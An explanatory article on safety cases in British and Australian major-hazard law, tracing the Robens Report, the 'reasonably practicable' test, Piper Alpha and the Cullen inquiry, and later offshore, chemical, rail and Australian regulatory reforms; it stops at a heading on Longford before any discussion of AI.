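# Safety cases in British and Commonwealth workplace safety law, and their transfer to other fields including AI

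## What is a safety case, and what kind of law does it belong to?

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write safety cases for oil platforms, nuclear power stations, chemical works and railways, mainly because the law requires it. In several of these industries, a company may not operate until a regulator has examined and accepted its argument. Britain developed the requirement as part of its workplace safety law. Australia, New Zealand and other Commonwealth countries adopted it, and people have since tried to apply it to tall buildings, health software and artificial intelligence.

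Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of a new oil platform in the British part of the North Sea must write a safety case and have the regulator accept it before operations begin. The operator must submit the case at least six months ahead, unless the regulator allows less time. Operations begin with the first drilling that could release petroleum from beneath the seabed, or when petroleum first arrives on board through a pipeline or well, whichever is earlier. The regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety agency, which acts jointly with a government minister for oil and gas. After accepting the case, the regulator can still direct the operator to revise it. If the regulator rejects the revisions, it can suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating.

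### What the operator has to show

The regulations call the responsible company the duty holder. This is the operator of a production platform, or the owner of an installation such as a mobile drilling rig. In its safety case, the duty holder must demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, has assessed the likelihood and consequences of those accidents, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control the risks. It must also show that its management system is good enough to ensure that it complies with the law, that it controls its contractors, and that someone sufficiently independent audits these arrangements.

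The term "major accident" covers fires, explosions, loss of control of a well and releases of dangerous substances that could kill or seriously injure people. It also covers major structural damage, certain diving accidents, any other work event that kills or seriously injures five or more people, and serious environmental harm that follows from most of these events. Ordinary safety law deals with other accidents, such as a fall on a wet stairway.

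A safety case overlaps with several more familiar things, such as the "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment that every British employer must carry out. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, compared the two in a lecture, *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996). He described the ordinary assessment as a guide to a judgement that the employer then makes for itself. He said an offshore safety case has to go a good deal further, because the operator must also make its case on management and audit, and must cover all the major hazards. An ordinary employer also doesn't need anyone to accept its assessment before it starts operating.

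A safety management system is the organisation and arrangements through which a company runs its business safely. It covers, for example, who signs the permit before a welder starts work, and who tests the shutdown valves and how often. The safety case contains the argument that this system is adequate. Peter Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, reported in *Safety Cases* (2002) that operators of some well-run installations submitted poor cases, while the cases for some poorly run installations made conditions look better than they were.

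In a certificate of conformity, an inspector attests that a piece of equipment meets a written standard. Allison (1995), who then headed HSE's offshore division, writes in *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation* that Britain's offshore regime before Piper Alpha relied largely on inspection, certification and specific rules about hardware. An inspector can certify that a crane meets the standard for cranes without considering whether it might drop its load on a gas line. The present regulations still provide for independent checking of safety-critical equipment, but the operator must consider the checker's reservations and then itself state that its list of critical items and its plan for maintaining them are suitable.

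### The Robens Report and the 1974 Act

Safety cases apply to a small number of very dangerous sites, which are also subject to a general law covering nearly all work in Britain. Most of that law's ideas come from one official inquiry. In May 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review workplace safety as a whole. Robens was a contentious choice. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) recounts that a tribunal had sharply criticised him and the Coal Board over the Aberfan disaster of 1966, in which a colliery waste tip collapsed onto a Welsh village.

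*Safety and Health at Work* (Robens, Beeby, Pike and colleagues, 1972), now usually known as the Robens Report, started from a toll of about 1,000 deaths and half a million injuries at work each year. The death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s. But the committee could find no clear trend in deaths within the 1960s, and it suspected that the old approach could achieve little more.

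Its main complaint was that there was too much law. Nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules had accumulated under nine groups of statutes, including 1903 regulations on cutting files by hand and others on a disused process for making lead compounds. Seven inspectorates in five departments enforced the law in England, and about five million workers had no statutory protection. The committee also doubted that the rules addressed the accidents people were having. In 1966 factory inspectors had watched 140 building sites for six months. Of the 270 reportable accidents in that time, only 50 clearly involved a breach of regulations. Most of the others came from habits of work, untidy sites and human error, which more rules would not have cured.

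From this the committee concluded that primary responsibility for accidents lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". It said the state should set a framework and industry should do much more of the regulating itself. Later safety law has followed this principle.

The committee had called apathy the most important single reason for accidents, and some readers thought this blamed the injured. In 1973 Theo Nichols and Peter Armstrong criticised the apathy thesis as superficial and warned that rules based on it would leave millions exposed. The trade unions had asked for more inspectors and heavier fines. By Ashton's account, the committee seems to have dismissed this view quickly. Sirrs (2015), in *Accidents and Apathy*, a history of the episode, argues that politicians and regulators nonetheless found self-regulation highly convincing then. More recently, Brodie (2025),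 in *Work and Health*, favourably reviewed a book that describes the half-century since as one of regulatory failure, while noting that the resulting Act is still Britain's principal measure.

That Act is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Under section 2, employers have a general duty to protect the health, safety and welfare of their employees as far as is "reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends protection to anyone else the business might affect, including the public. Breach of either duty is a crime. The Act also created HSE, which enforces it. The courts have read these duties broadly. In a 1993 case about legionnaires' disease bacteria in the cooling tower of the Science Museum in London, the judges held that "risk" in section 3 meant the possibility of danger, so the prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had been in danger.

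### Prescriptive and goal-setting rules

The Robens committee wanted most regulations to state an objective and leave the method to the employer. Wilkinson uses two old British machinery rules to illustrate the difference between this goal-setting approach and prescriptive regulation, which fixes the precaution. The power press regulations of 1965 were prescriptive. After the tools in a press had been set, nobody could use it until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 set a goal, that "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and the employer had to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them.

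A goal-setting duty can be strict. Cullen separates how detailed a duty is from how strict it is, and the fencing rule shows why. It gave no detail, yet it was on its face absolute, with no exception for cost, although the courts later softened it by reading "dangerous" to mean foreseeably dangerous. Prescriptive rules can also work. Observers widely credited the power press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson believes the rules would have done much less without active inspectors. Power presses are close to ideal for detailed rules, since there are many similar machines and they injure people in known ways.

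Detailed rules go out of date, cannot cover every contingency, and encourage people to think that safety means obeying the list. But everyone knows what a specific rule requires, and an inspector can easily tell when somebody has broken it. Cullen also distinguishes rules that are "prescriptive in outcome", which spell out the precaution itself, from rules that are "prescriptive in process", which spell out the steps by which the employer must find its own precautions. Safety case regulations are fairly prescriptive in process. They require the operator to identify hazards, evaluate risks and arrange audits, but mostly do not specify what the resulting platform should look like.

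### What "reasonably practicable" means

Almost everything in this system depends on the phrase "reasonably practicable". The leading interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it had been reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that the phrase was narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may leave the precaution out only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

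So this is not an ordinary cost-benefit test, in which a precaution costing slightly more than it is worth would fail. HSE, in the principles it publishes for its own inspectors, calls gross disproportion a bias on the side of safety. It expresses the bias as a ratio:

sacrifice ÷ benefit of the risk reduction

An employer may reject a measure only when this ratio is grossly above one. HSE believes that the ratio an employer must tolerate should rise with the risk, but it has never set a formula for how far. It holds that a company's ability to pay is irrelevant, and that where several options pass the test, the company must choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk. Specialists usually word the standard differently, saying that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE applies the same tests to both wordings.

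The test from Edwards has a weaker legal footing than people suggest when they cite it. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the trade magazine SHP, notes that Edwards was a personal injury claim decided a quarter of a century before the 1974 Act. HSE concedes that the courts have given little guidance, and that no authoritative case supports its view that the ratio should rise with the risk. The burden of proof is clear, however. Once the prosecution has shown that a workplace was unsafe, the employer has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

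### Why a general duty leaves a gap

A general duty works best where accidents are common enough for people to learn from them. Inspectors and courts know what a proper machine guard looks like, for example. HSE says it probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what a company does with recognised good practice, and a company that follows good practice rarely has to evaluate the risk from scratch. This shortcut often fails for major hazards. HSE warns that good practice covering all the risks may not exist, and that this is particularly likely in safety case industries.

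Experience is also a poor guide to rare catastrophes. A platform with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year will get through a decade unharmed about 99 times in 100. A platform ten times safer would do only slightly better, so the people on board could not tell from their own records which one they were on. The evidence behind the Robens Report came largely from everyday accidents, such as falls and dropped tools on building sites and in factories. But the committee also warned that industry was storing explosive and flammable materials on a new scale, and that it would be irresponsible "merely to assume that the improbable will not happen".

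Weighing risk against cost is also difficult when accidents are rare but severe. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), Lord Jauncey held that the likelihood of a risk coming about must be weighed against the cost of eliminating it. A very unlikely event therefore counts for less. Severity can in principle make up for that, since a small chance of killing two hundred people may still be a large risk, and HSE holds that employers should give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. But estimates of risk are most uncertain for rare, severe events. Under the general duty alone, the company that would pay for the precaution also makes the estimate, which may not be checked by anyone outside the company until after an accident. Inspectors can order dangerous work to stop, but only if they recognise the danger.

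More detailed rules would not close the gap. Cullen uses a colliery accident to explain why. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley in Northumberland broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later new legislation required at least two outlets from every seam, a single rule that made sense for every mine in the country. By contrast, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 followed a badly designed modification to one particular plant. Cullen argues that major accidents of this kind often come from several factors coinciding and are unlikely to repeat exactly. A rule written to prevent the last accident may therefore do little to prevent the next, so someone has to examine each installation for the particular ways it could fail.

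Asquith had already said that the owner must do the weighing before the accident. A safety case regime also requires the owner to write it down and show it to people with the expertise to challenge it.

Safety case laws vary in how much control they give the regulator. The strictest form is licensing, which Britain uses for nuclear sites, where an adequate safety case is one of the licence conditions. The expert committee that advised on major hazards after Flixborough thought that licensing tends to shift responsibility from the operator to the licensing body and that it discourages innovation. Britain's 1984 rules for onshore chemical sites required operators to submit a safety case, which the rules called a safety report. The regulator could demand improvements but did not formally accept the report. Offshore, acceptance became a condition of operating, as Cullen had recommended.

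Once its case is accepted, the operator must also follow the procedures in it. Failing to do so is an offence unless the operator can establish a defence, for example that following them would have been worse for safety and there was no time to revise the case. Cullen calls this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". Wilkinson thinks the usual labels do not fit, because the operator sets its own rules, as in self-regulation, but once accepted they bind it as tightly as any prescriptive code. He insists that none of this works without a well-resourced regulator to check what happens on the installation.

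### The countries that share this law

"Anglo-Commonwealth" here means Britain, Australia, New Zealand and other Commonwealth countries that have borrowed from the same model. Their laws are similar partly because these countries inherited England's common law, and the general duties of the 1974 Act were modelled on duties that employers already owed under it. Their reformers also read the same documents. The Robens Report strongly influenced a model Act that the Australian states had drafted by 1974. After Piper Alpha, Wilkinson notes, Australia studied Cullen's inquiry report and adopted safety cases for its own offshore industry.

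When Britain implemented European directives through a major set of workplace regulations in the early 1990s, its drafters added the words "reasonably practicable" to several of the regulations. The words appear nowhere in the directives, so membership of the European Union did not give Britain's neighbours the same law. In 2005 the European Commission challenged the qualification as too generous to employers, but the European Court of Justice ruled for Britain in 2007.

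## How did Britain come to require safety cases?

Britain has no single safety case law. Governments wrote a separate one for each industry over some 35 years, usually after a disaster.

### Nuclear sites and chemical works

Nuclear power came first. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale in north-west England, built to make plutonium for weapons, caught fire and spread radioactive material over nearby farmland. Parliament introduced licensing for nuclear sites in 1959 and re-enacted it in the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The licence now includes the requirement for a safety case. The usual justification for licensing, given by Cullen, is that people see the hazard as too great for anything weaker. But the licensing body has to invest heavily in expertise, and its main threat, taking the licence away, is a blunt one.

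The chemical industry followed after the explosion at Flixborough in Lincolnshire on 1 June 1974, while the bill that became the Health and Safety at Work Act was still before Parliament. Hot cyclohexane escaped under pressure from the badly modified plant, and the vapour exploded, killing 28 workers. HSE then appointed a panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. In 1976 the committee proposed a strategy that Allison summarises as identification, prevention and control, and mitigation. Companies would tell the authorities which sites could cause a major accident, assess how likely and how serious the accidents were, and choose precautions to match. Since some risk would always remain, planners would keep vulnerable people away from the plants, and there would be emergency plans and warnings for the neighbours. In its second report in 1979, the committee called its approach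 "supervised self-regulation".

HSE planned to begin with British regulations on surveying hazards, but an accident in Italy changed its plans. In 1976 a chemical works at Seveso, near Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin, which is highly toxic. In response, European governments agreed a directive in 1982 that, by Allison's account, owed much to the British committee's ideas. Britain implemented it through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 (CIMAH).

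Under CIMAH, a manufacturer had to submit a written safety report describing the dangerous substances on the site, the installation, the management system, possible major accidents, and the measures to prevent them or limit their effects. The plant did not need HSE's acceptance to operate. The government amended the regulations in 1987, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India. In 1988, after a warehouse fire in Switzerland, it extended them to more storage sites.

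### Offshore oil before 1988

CIMAH did not apply to oil platforms, which were regulated separately. In 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in the North Sea. The inquiry pointed out that the authorities could punish poor safety procedures only by revoking the operator's licence. Parliament responded with the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971. Barrell, the head of HSE's new offshore division, explains in the 1992 paper *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the Act created the post of offshore installation manager, with powers like those of a ship's master. Detailed regulations followed on construction, operations and emergency procedures. The Department of Energy, which also promoted oil and gas production, enforced them, and the Robens reforms left them largely untouched.

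In 1980 a committee under J. H. Burgoyne reviewed these arrangements. Frank Dobson, Labour's energy spokesman, later told the House of Commons that Burgoyne had called for goal-setting rules and a single agency, and had warned against delay (Hansard, 1990). But most of the committee preferred to leave safety with the Department of Energy, and the government did so. Dobson also said that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations in 1988. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, replied that the number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60.

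### Piper Alpha

Occidental operated Piper Alpha, a platform about 110 miles from Aberdeen at the hub of a network of platforms joined by oil and gas pipelines. On the day of the disaster, 6 July 1988, 226 people were on board. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), an American engineering body's summary of the inquiry report, traces the disaster to two jobs on one pump.

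The pump handled condensate, a liquid made up of light hydrocarbons such as propane. It was out of service for repair, and maintenance workers had also removed its pressure relief valve for testing and loosely fitted a blank plate over the open pipe. Each job had its own work permit, a form that a supervisor uses to authorise work and warn operators that equipment is unfit for use. When the shift ended with the valve job unfinished, the supervisor suspended its permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators that the job was unfinished. At the handover the outgoing shift mentioned the pump but not the valve, and nobody had logged the valve work. Neither permit referred to the other, and staff had probably filed them in different places.

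Later that evening the other condensate pump failed. The control room staff needed a pump to keep production going and knew only about the repair permit, so they returned the first pump to service. People near the pump could not easily see that the valve was missing. Condensate leaked from the loose plate and ignited. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that as little as 30 kg may have escaped, over thirty seconds. Little physical evidence survived, but the inquiry found this the most likely explanation.

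Most of the deaths resulted from what happened after the explosion, which ruptured oil lines and cut Piper Alpha's communications. Managers on the neighbouring platforms knew something was wrong but assumed someone would tell them to shut down if necessary. They took between 30 and 60 minutes to shut down, and meanwhile their pipelines fed the fire. The heat weakened the gas pipelines that rose from the seabed to the platform. When these burst, gas burned at a rate equal to the United Kingdom's entire consumption, and neither ships nor helicopters could carry out a rescue.

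The crew had switched the diesel fire pumps to manual because divers were in the water, and after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Many of the men gathered in the accommodation block, as they had been trained to do, and waited for instructions, but none came. Smoke killed 81 of them there. The survivors found their own way to the sea, some by jumping from a great height. In all, 165 of the people on board died, along with two rescuers.

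Occidental's managers had received warnings about much of this. A worker had died in 1987 partly because of a fault in the permit system, and the company pleaded guilty in court but made no substantial improvement. Staff were leaving signatures and gas test results off permits, and in the inquiry's words "the procedure was knowingly and flagrantly disregarded". The lead safety operator, who monitored the system, reported no problems, and managers took the lack of bad news as evidence that all was well. In May 1988 tests had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the module where the fire was later most severe. About a year before the disaster, an engineering report had warned that a large gas fire could endanger the evacuation of the platform. Managers thought such a fire unlikely and relied on the existing protective systems. The crew had not held a full-scale shutdown drill for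 three years.

A rule requiring work permits would not have helped, because Occidental already had a permit procedure. Somebody needed to check whether people followed it, which is why Cullen wanted the safety case to cover the management system and its audit. A proper study of major hazards would also have had to cover the gas pipelines, which would have taken several days to empty and had no fire protection on the pipeline side of the shut-off valves. If Occidental had been required to show how its crew would survive a fire and get off the platform, it would have had to ask how long the air in the accommodation block would stay breathable.

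On the day the government published Cullen's report, the Labour MP Marjorie Mowlam pointed out that a fire protection audit in 1983 had already recommended that Occidental end its practice of switching the pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water. She asked why anyone should expect the next audit to work better. Wakeham answered that the regulator would make sure that operators audited their management of safety. This only partly addressed her objection, since Occidental had an audit and did not act on it. Cullen's recommendation went further. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, quote him as saying that the regulator should review a selection of the operator's audits, carry out further audits itself, and inspect regularly to verify the results.

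### What Cullen recommended

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations on 12 November 1990, the day it published his report. Cullen thought that the Department of Energy's inspections had focused too much on hardware and too little on how companies managed safety. In the Commons, Dobson, for the opposition, quoted his description of the inspectors as "inadequately trained, guided and led", while Wakeham, for the government, said that Cullen considered individual inspectors competent but the system wrong. On Wakeham's reading, more inspections of the old kind would not have been enough.

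Wakeham explained the reasoning more fully in a debate the following March (Hansard, 1991). His reasons included the familiar points that the operator has to manage safety and that no rulebook can cover every situation. He added that safety objectives conflict in such cramped surroundings, and somebody has to find the best balance. The fire pumps are a good example, although Wakeham didn't use it. Starting them automatically protects the crew from fire but can endanger a diver near the water intake.

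Cullen therefore wanted each operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The case had to cover the management system and the major hazards, and show that people on board would have a temporary safe refuge and a means of evacuation, escape and rescue. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case, and operators of existing installations were to submit theirs as soon as practicable. New regulations, mostly setting goals, would replace the old ones. Cullen also made recommendations on emergency planning and involving the workforce.

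Cullen expected some detailed rules to remain. The government had already made one in 1989, when it required emergency shutdown valves on the pipelines connected to platforms. He later cited this rule as an example of a strict duty. Like the second mine shaft required after the Hartley disaster, the valves were a precaution that made sense across the industry.

Cullen also recommended a single regulator for offshore safety and, on balance, placed it within HSE. Wakeham, defending his own Department of Energy, told the Commons that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production ahead of safety, and had not rested his conclusion on the question of independence. Wakeham said the change was needed because the industry had become more complex since 1980 and HSE more capable. Alick Buchanan-Smith, a member of Wakeham's party with constituents who had lost relatives on Piper Alpha,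 still thought it important that people should see the regulator as independent.

HSE took over in April 1991 with about 100 staff. A year later, according to Barrell, it had 226, including 108 inspectors, and aimed for about 400 by 1994. The government promised to raise the budget from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95. The Offshore Safety Act 1992 gave HSE the power to enforce offshore law in its own right, and brought the older offshore laws under the 1974 Act so that ministers could replace them with goal-setting regulations.

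### The offshore regulations of 1992

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Existing installations could continue to operate for a time if their owners had submitted a safety case, but after 30 November 1995 they could not lawfully operate without an accepted one.

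The case had to cover management, audit and major hazards, much as it does today. HSE also expected quantitative risk assessment, or QRA, a calculation of how often accidents will happen and how many people they will harm. Some companies thought HSE relied on it too much. Barrell replied that QRA should support engineering judgement and never replace it.

Formal acceptance of safety cases went further than CIMAH, the rules for chemical sites. CIMAH only required manufacturers to provide information, whereas offshore operators had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate. Barrell argued that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then decline to say whether it had succeeded. He also argued that offshore workers had a stronger claim to extra assurance because they were isolated and exposed.

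The companies objected more to the refuge. Cullen's analysis had mainly concerned large fixed platforms like Piper Alpha, and the owners of small or mobile installations doubted that it applied to theirs. HSE agreed that the right refuge would depend on the installation, and left each duty holder to propose and justify one. But it refused to drop minimum standards altogether and negotiate each case without them.

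*U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) reports that HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by the November 1995 deadline and refused none. Baily, an HSE inspector, says that HSE accepted many of them only after the operator had committed to a major programme of improvements, which there had not been time to finish by the deadline.

Three more sets of regulations followed in 1995 and 1996, covering fire, explosion and emergency response; management and administration; and design and construction. Allison estimated that they would remove more than 80% of the earlier prescriptive offshore law. They also replaced the old certificates with independent verification of safety-critical equipment.

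### The versions of 2005 and 2015, and the extension of 2026

The 2005 regulations kept the definition of a major accident and mainly changed the procedure. Under the 1992 regulations, operators had to resubmit their safety cases every three years. After the new regulations took effect in 2006, acceptance lasted for the life of the installation. The duty holder had to review the case thoroughly at least every five years, but needed new acceptance only for material changes. When designing a new platform, the duty holder now sent HSE a shorter notification instead of a full safety case.

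Another disaster, the April 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, led to the 2015 version. The European Union responded in 2013 with a directive that required safety cases, under another name, throughout its offshore industry, and Britain rewrote its regulations to comply. Operators now had to consider serious environmental harm from major accidents as well as harm to people. The definition of a major accident now included loss of well control but no longer included a helicopter colliding with the installation. Companies had to adopt a corporate policy for preventing major accidents, and the energy ministry returned as HSE's partner in a joint regulator.

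Thompson and Taylor, two safety consultants, count 17 regulations in the 1992 version and 41 in the 2015 version. They complain that the government added the European requirements without asking which existing requirements reduced the risk of major accidents.

The 2015 regulations are still in force, and since 6 April 2026 they have also covered offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production. In its response to a consultation on the change, HSE (2026) explained that the original text dealt with oil and gas and did not clearly apply to these new industries. Most respondents supported the extension, but four doubted that safety case regulations made sense for carbon storage projects with no installation at sea. Unusually, Britain extended the requirement before an accident in the industry concerned. Companies in both industries must now produce safety cases and make emergency arrangements,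 according to HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production*.

### Chemical sites after CIMAH

Onshore, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999, or COMAH, replaced CIMAH and implemented the second Seveso directive. As Allison predicted in 1995, COMAH narrowed the gap with the offshore rules. Operators of the most hazardous sites must submit a safety report that demonstrates that they have taken the necessary measures, and does not just describe them. The regulator must examine the report, tell the operator its conclusions, and prohibit operation if the measures are seriously deficient. Unlike HSE offshore, however, it does not formally accept the report.

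A new version of the COMAH regulations took effect on 1 June 2015 and is still the governing law. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* explains that it implements the third Seveso directive, except for the rules on land-use planning. The government policy paper *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, updated in April 2026, states that in England the Environment Agency enforces the regulations jointly with HSE or, at nuclear sites, with the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Operators pay for much of this supervision. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* gives HSE's hourly charges from April 2026 as £218 for COMAH work and £332 for offshore safety.

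### The railways, which adopted safety cases and gave them up

Privatisation brought safety cases to the railways. The government was about to divide British Rail, the state railway, among many private companies. The Independent reported a warning at a London seminar that firms with little or no experience of running trains might enter the industry, and that accidents might increase if controls were inadequate. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force in February 1994. HSE accepted the safety case of Railtrack, the company that owned the track, and Railtrack accepted those of the companies that ran trains on it. As in the offshore industry, a company that did not follow its accepted case committed an offence.

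In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London and 31 people died. The *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000*, in force from the end of 2000, transferred the job of accepting train companies' safety cases from Railtrack to HSE.

The new arrangement lasted less than six years. In 2004 the European Union adopted a directive that set up a common system of railway safety regulation, partly to open the market to operators from other member states. Britain had to introduce the directive's safety certificates, and the government used the change to deregulate. It wanted fewer operators to need formal permission, and a faster and less bureaucratic process for those that did. The Department for Transport's *Second post implementation review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems* regulations also lists the aim of redirecting inspectors to check "on the ground" that operators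 were controlling their risks. None of these reasons was a finding that safety cases had failed to prevent accidents.

Since October 2006 a main-line train company has needed a safety management system and a safety certificate, and the track manager has needed a safety authorisation. The rail regulator can revoke the certificate or the authorisation, and the holder must then stop operating. Tramways and lines that run at no more than 40 kilometres an hour need a written management system but no certificate. The Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* regulations, published in 2016, describes the new requirement as similar to the "detailed safety case regime" it replaced. The main-line railway kept the management system and the need for permission but dropped the detailed safety case. In 2021 the department recommended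 keeping the regulations, though on fairly thin evidence, as it had notified about 400 people of its survey and received 32 replies.

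## How did Australia, New Zealand and other Commonwealth countries adapt the model?

Australia found it much easier to copy Britain's safety case than the regulator that examines it. It began moving its offshore oil and gas industry to safety cases in 1992, two years after the Cullen Report, but had no single offshore safety regulator until 2005. On land, it had a national standard for major hazards from 1996, but the state of Victoria had still not put that standard into law when a gas plant exploded there in 1998.

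### Australian safety cases offshore

Under a 1967 Act, the federal government made the law for most of Australia's offshore waters, while the states and the Northern Territory administered it. The new safety case had three parts: a description of the facility, an assessment of its hazards, and an account of the safety management system. As in Britain, the operator had to show that risks were as low as reasonably practicable.

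One Australian requirement brought back some detailed rules. *Offshore Petroleum Safety Regulation* (Bills and Agostini, 2009), a review for the federal government, explains that operators had to list every Australian and international standard they applied, and that each listed standard then became legally binding. An operator could choose its own pipeline code, for example, but then had to follow it.

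At first, the Australian state and territory authorities that handled oil and gas development also assessed the safety cases, so Australia had not adopted Cullen's separation of safety from the promotion of the industry. In 1996 the federal government asked Barrell, who had led HSE's offshore division, to review the arrangements. According to Bills and Agostini, he found too little written evidence of what the regulators had done and thought the penalties quite inadequate for the seriousness of the possible offences.

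The next review, *Australian Offshore Petroleum Safety Case Review* (Finnestad, Ognedal and Spence, 2000), was harsher, concluding that the whole framework was too complicated and could not ensure effective regulation. Finnestad and Ognedal came from Norway's petroleum regulator and Spence from a private safety company. They met about 200 people from companies, unions and regulators. Some companies with a platform joined by pipeline to an onshore plant said they faced up to four regulatory regimes for what they regarded as one system. Floating production ships came under both the safety case rules and the prescriptive Navigation Act 1912. The safety case regulations did not let inspectors issue improvement notices, so inspectors had few options short of halting operations and often relied on state workplace law instead.

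The regulators were also short-staffed. They paid far less than the industry did, and some hired consultants to assess safety cases. In such a small market, those consultants might also depend on the oil companies for work. The federal department was supposed to audit the state regulators, but they said it had no technical capacity. Some in the industry told the team that they would rather "fund one highly competent regulator rather than 6 semi-competent ones".

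Much of this was opinion, and companies had an obvious interest in dealing with fewer regulators. But the unions also wanted a single regulator, and the team had itself audited three of the existing regulators. The team was less rigorous about results. Most of the people it met said safety culture had improved greatly, without a matching improvement in injury figures. The team accepted that the culture had improved, and thought it unimportant how much of this was due to safety cases.

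Finnestad and colleagues recommended a national authority in which 12 specialists would assess all the safety cases and small regional offices would audit the platforms. The states had opposed an earlier proposal for a single regulator because it would reduce their role. This time the governments agreed, and the National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority (NOPSA) began work on 1 January 2005. Industry levies funded it, and its first chief executive came from HSE.

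### Varanus Island, Montara and the second regulator

On 3 June 2008 a corroded gas pipeline ruptured and exploded at Apache Energy's plant on Varanus Island, off Western Australia. Nobody died, but the state lost about 30% of its gas supply. The federal and state governments appointed Kym Bills, head of the national transport accident investigation agency, and David Agostini, a former oil executive, to examine how the plant had been regulated.

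Apache went to court, and in May 2009 the Federal Court held that the state could not give the inquiry documents it had compelled the company to produce under state pipeline law, because assisting the inquiry was not one of that law's purposes. The governments then split the work into a report on national regulation and a separate state investigation of the explosion. In response, Bills and Agostini recommended an independent body to investigate serious oil and gas accidents, so that the lessons would not depend on the outcome of litigation.

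The reviewers found that a "confusing mishmash" of jurisdictions remained even with a single regulator, NOPSA. It had no powers of its own over Western Australia's internal waters and some of its islands. It could also examine the integrity of equipment only where a failure might hurt people, so an isolated stretch of pipeline could fall outside its remit. Senior officials in the state's resources department realised this only after NOPSA had opened. By then, some of the department's staff who might have done the work had moved to NOPSA. NOPSA had signed 19 agreements to cooperate with other agencies, but in some cases the reviewers could find no evidence that the two sides had ever met.

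The reviewers also thought NOPSA, which had about 55 staff, needed about 75, including up to 50 inspectors. Its inspectors spent 42% of their time on inspection and audit and 30% on assessing safety cases. The reviewers wanted more emphasis on checking what operators did, with an average of two audits a year at every staffed facility. No offshore worker had died between the start of 2005 and the middle of 2008, but reported dangerous occurrences had risen from 177 to 299 in the last year.

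Australia's National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority (NOPSA) had weak intermediate enforcement powers. The maximum fine for a company that breached its duties was A$550,000, which was small compared with an oil company's profits, and NOPSA had won one prosecution in four years. It could withdraw its acceptance of a safety case, but shutting down a major gas producer would have had serious economic and political consequences. Bills and Agostini proposed daily fines for ignoring a notice, and allowing NOPSA to publish the names of companies it took action against. Norway's regulator already published its orders and considered the publicity more effective than fines.

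The two reviews disagreed about how close a regulator should be to the companies. In 2000 the reviewers worried that companies would gain an advantage over regulators, and advised regulators to keep a little distance. NOPSA did so, partly to avoid compromising later prosecutions. In 2009 the reviewers called NOPSA too hands-off and narrowly legalistic, and said it should help inexperienced operators much earlier. NOPSA had also told them that it could not challenge weak leadership or a poor safety culture in a safety case, because the regulations mentioned neither. The reviewers recommended changing the regulations.

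Bills and Agostini finished their report in June 2009. On 21 August a well blew out at Montara, a field in the Timor Sea operated by PTTEP Australasia, a subsidiary of Thailand's national oil company. The workers escaped, but oil and gas leaked for more than ten weeks. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed, and the company had installed only one of the two pressure-tight caps it had planned as further barriers. The government's commission of inquiry blamed the company's poor practices. It also criticised the Northern Territory's resources department for doing too little to check the well operations it approved.

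NOPSA regulated safety on the rig, but the territory regulated the integrity of the well, on which everyone's lives depended. This weakness was known by April 2009, when the Productivity Commission, a federal advisory body, recommended giving NOPSA responsibility for the integrity of both wells and pipelines.

The federal government did this in 2011. In January 2012 it replaced NOPSA with the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), which also regulates environmental management. This went against both 2009 reviews. The Productivity Commission had advised, on balance, against giving the safety regulator environmental work, and Bills and Agostini had agreed, while admitting there were good arguments on both sides. After Montara, dividing responsibility for the same well seemed more dangerous than combining the two roles.

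### Longford

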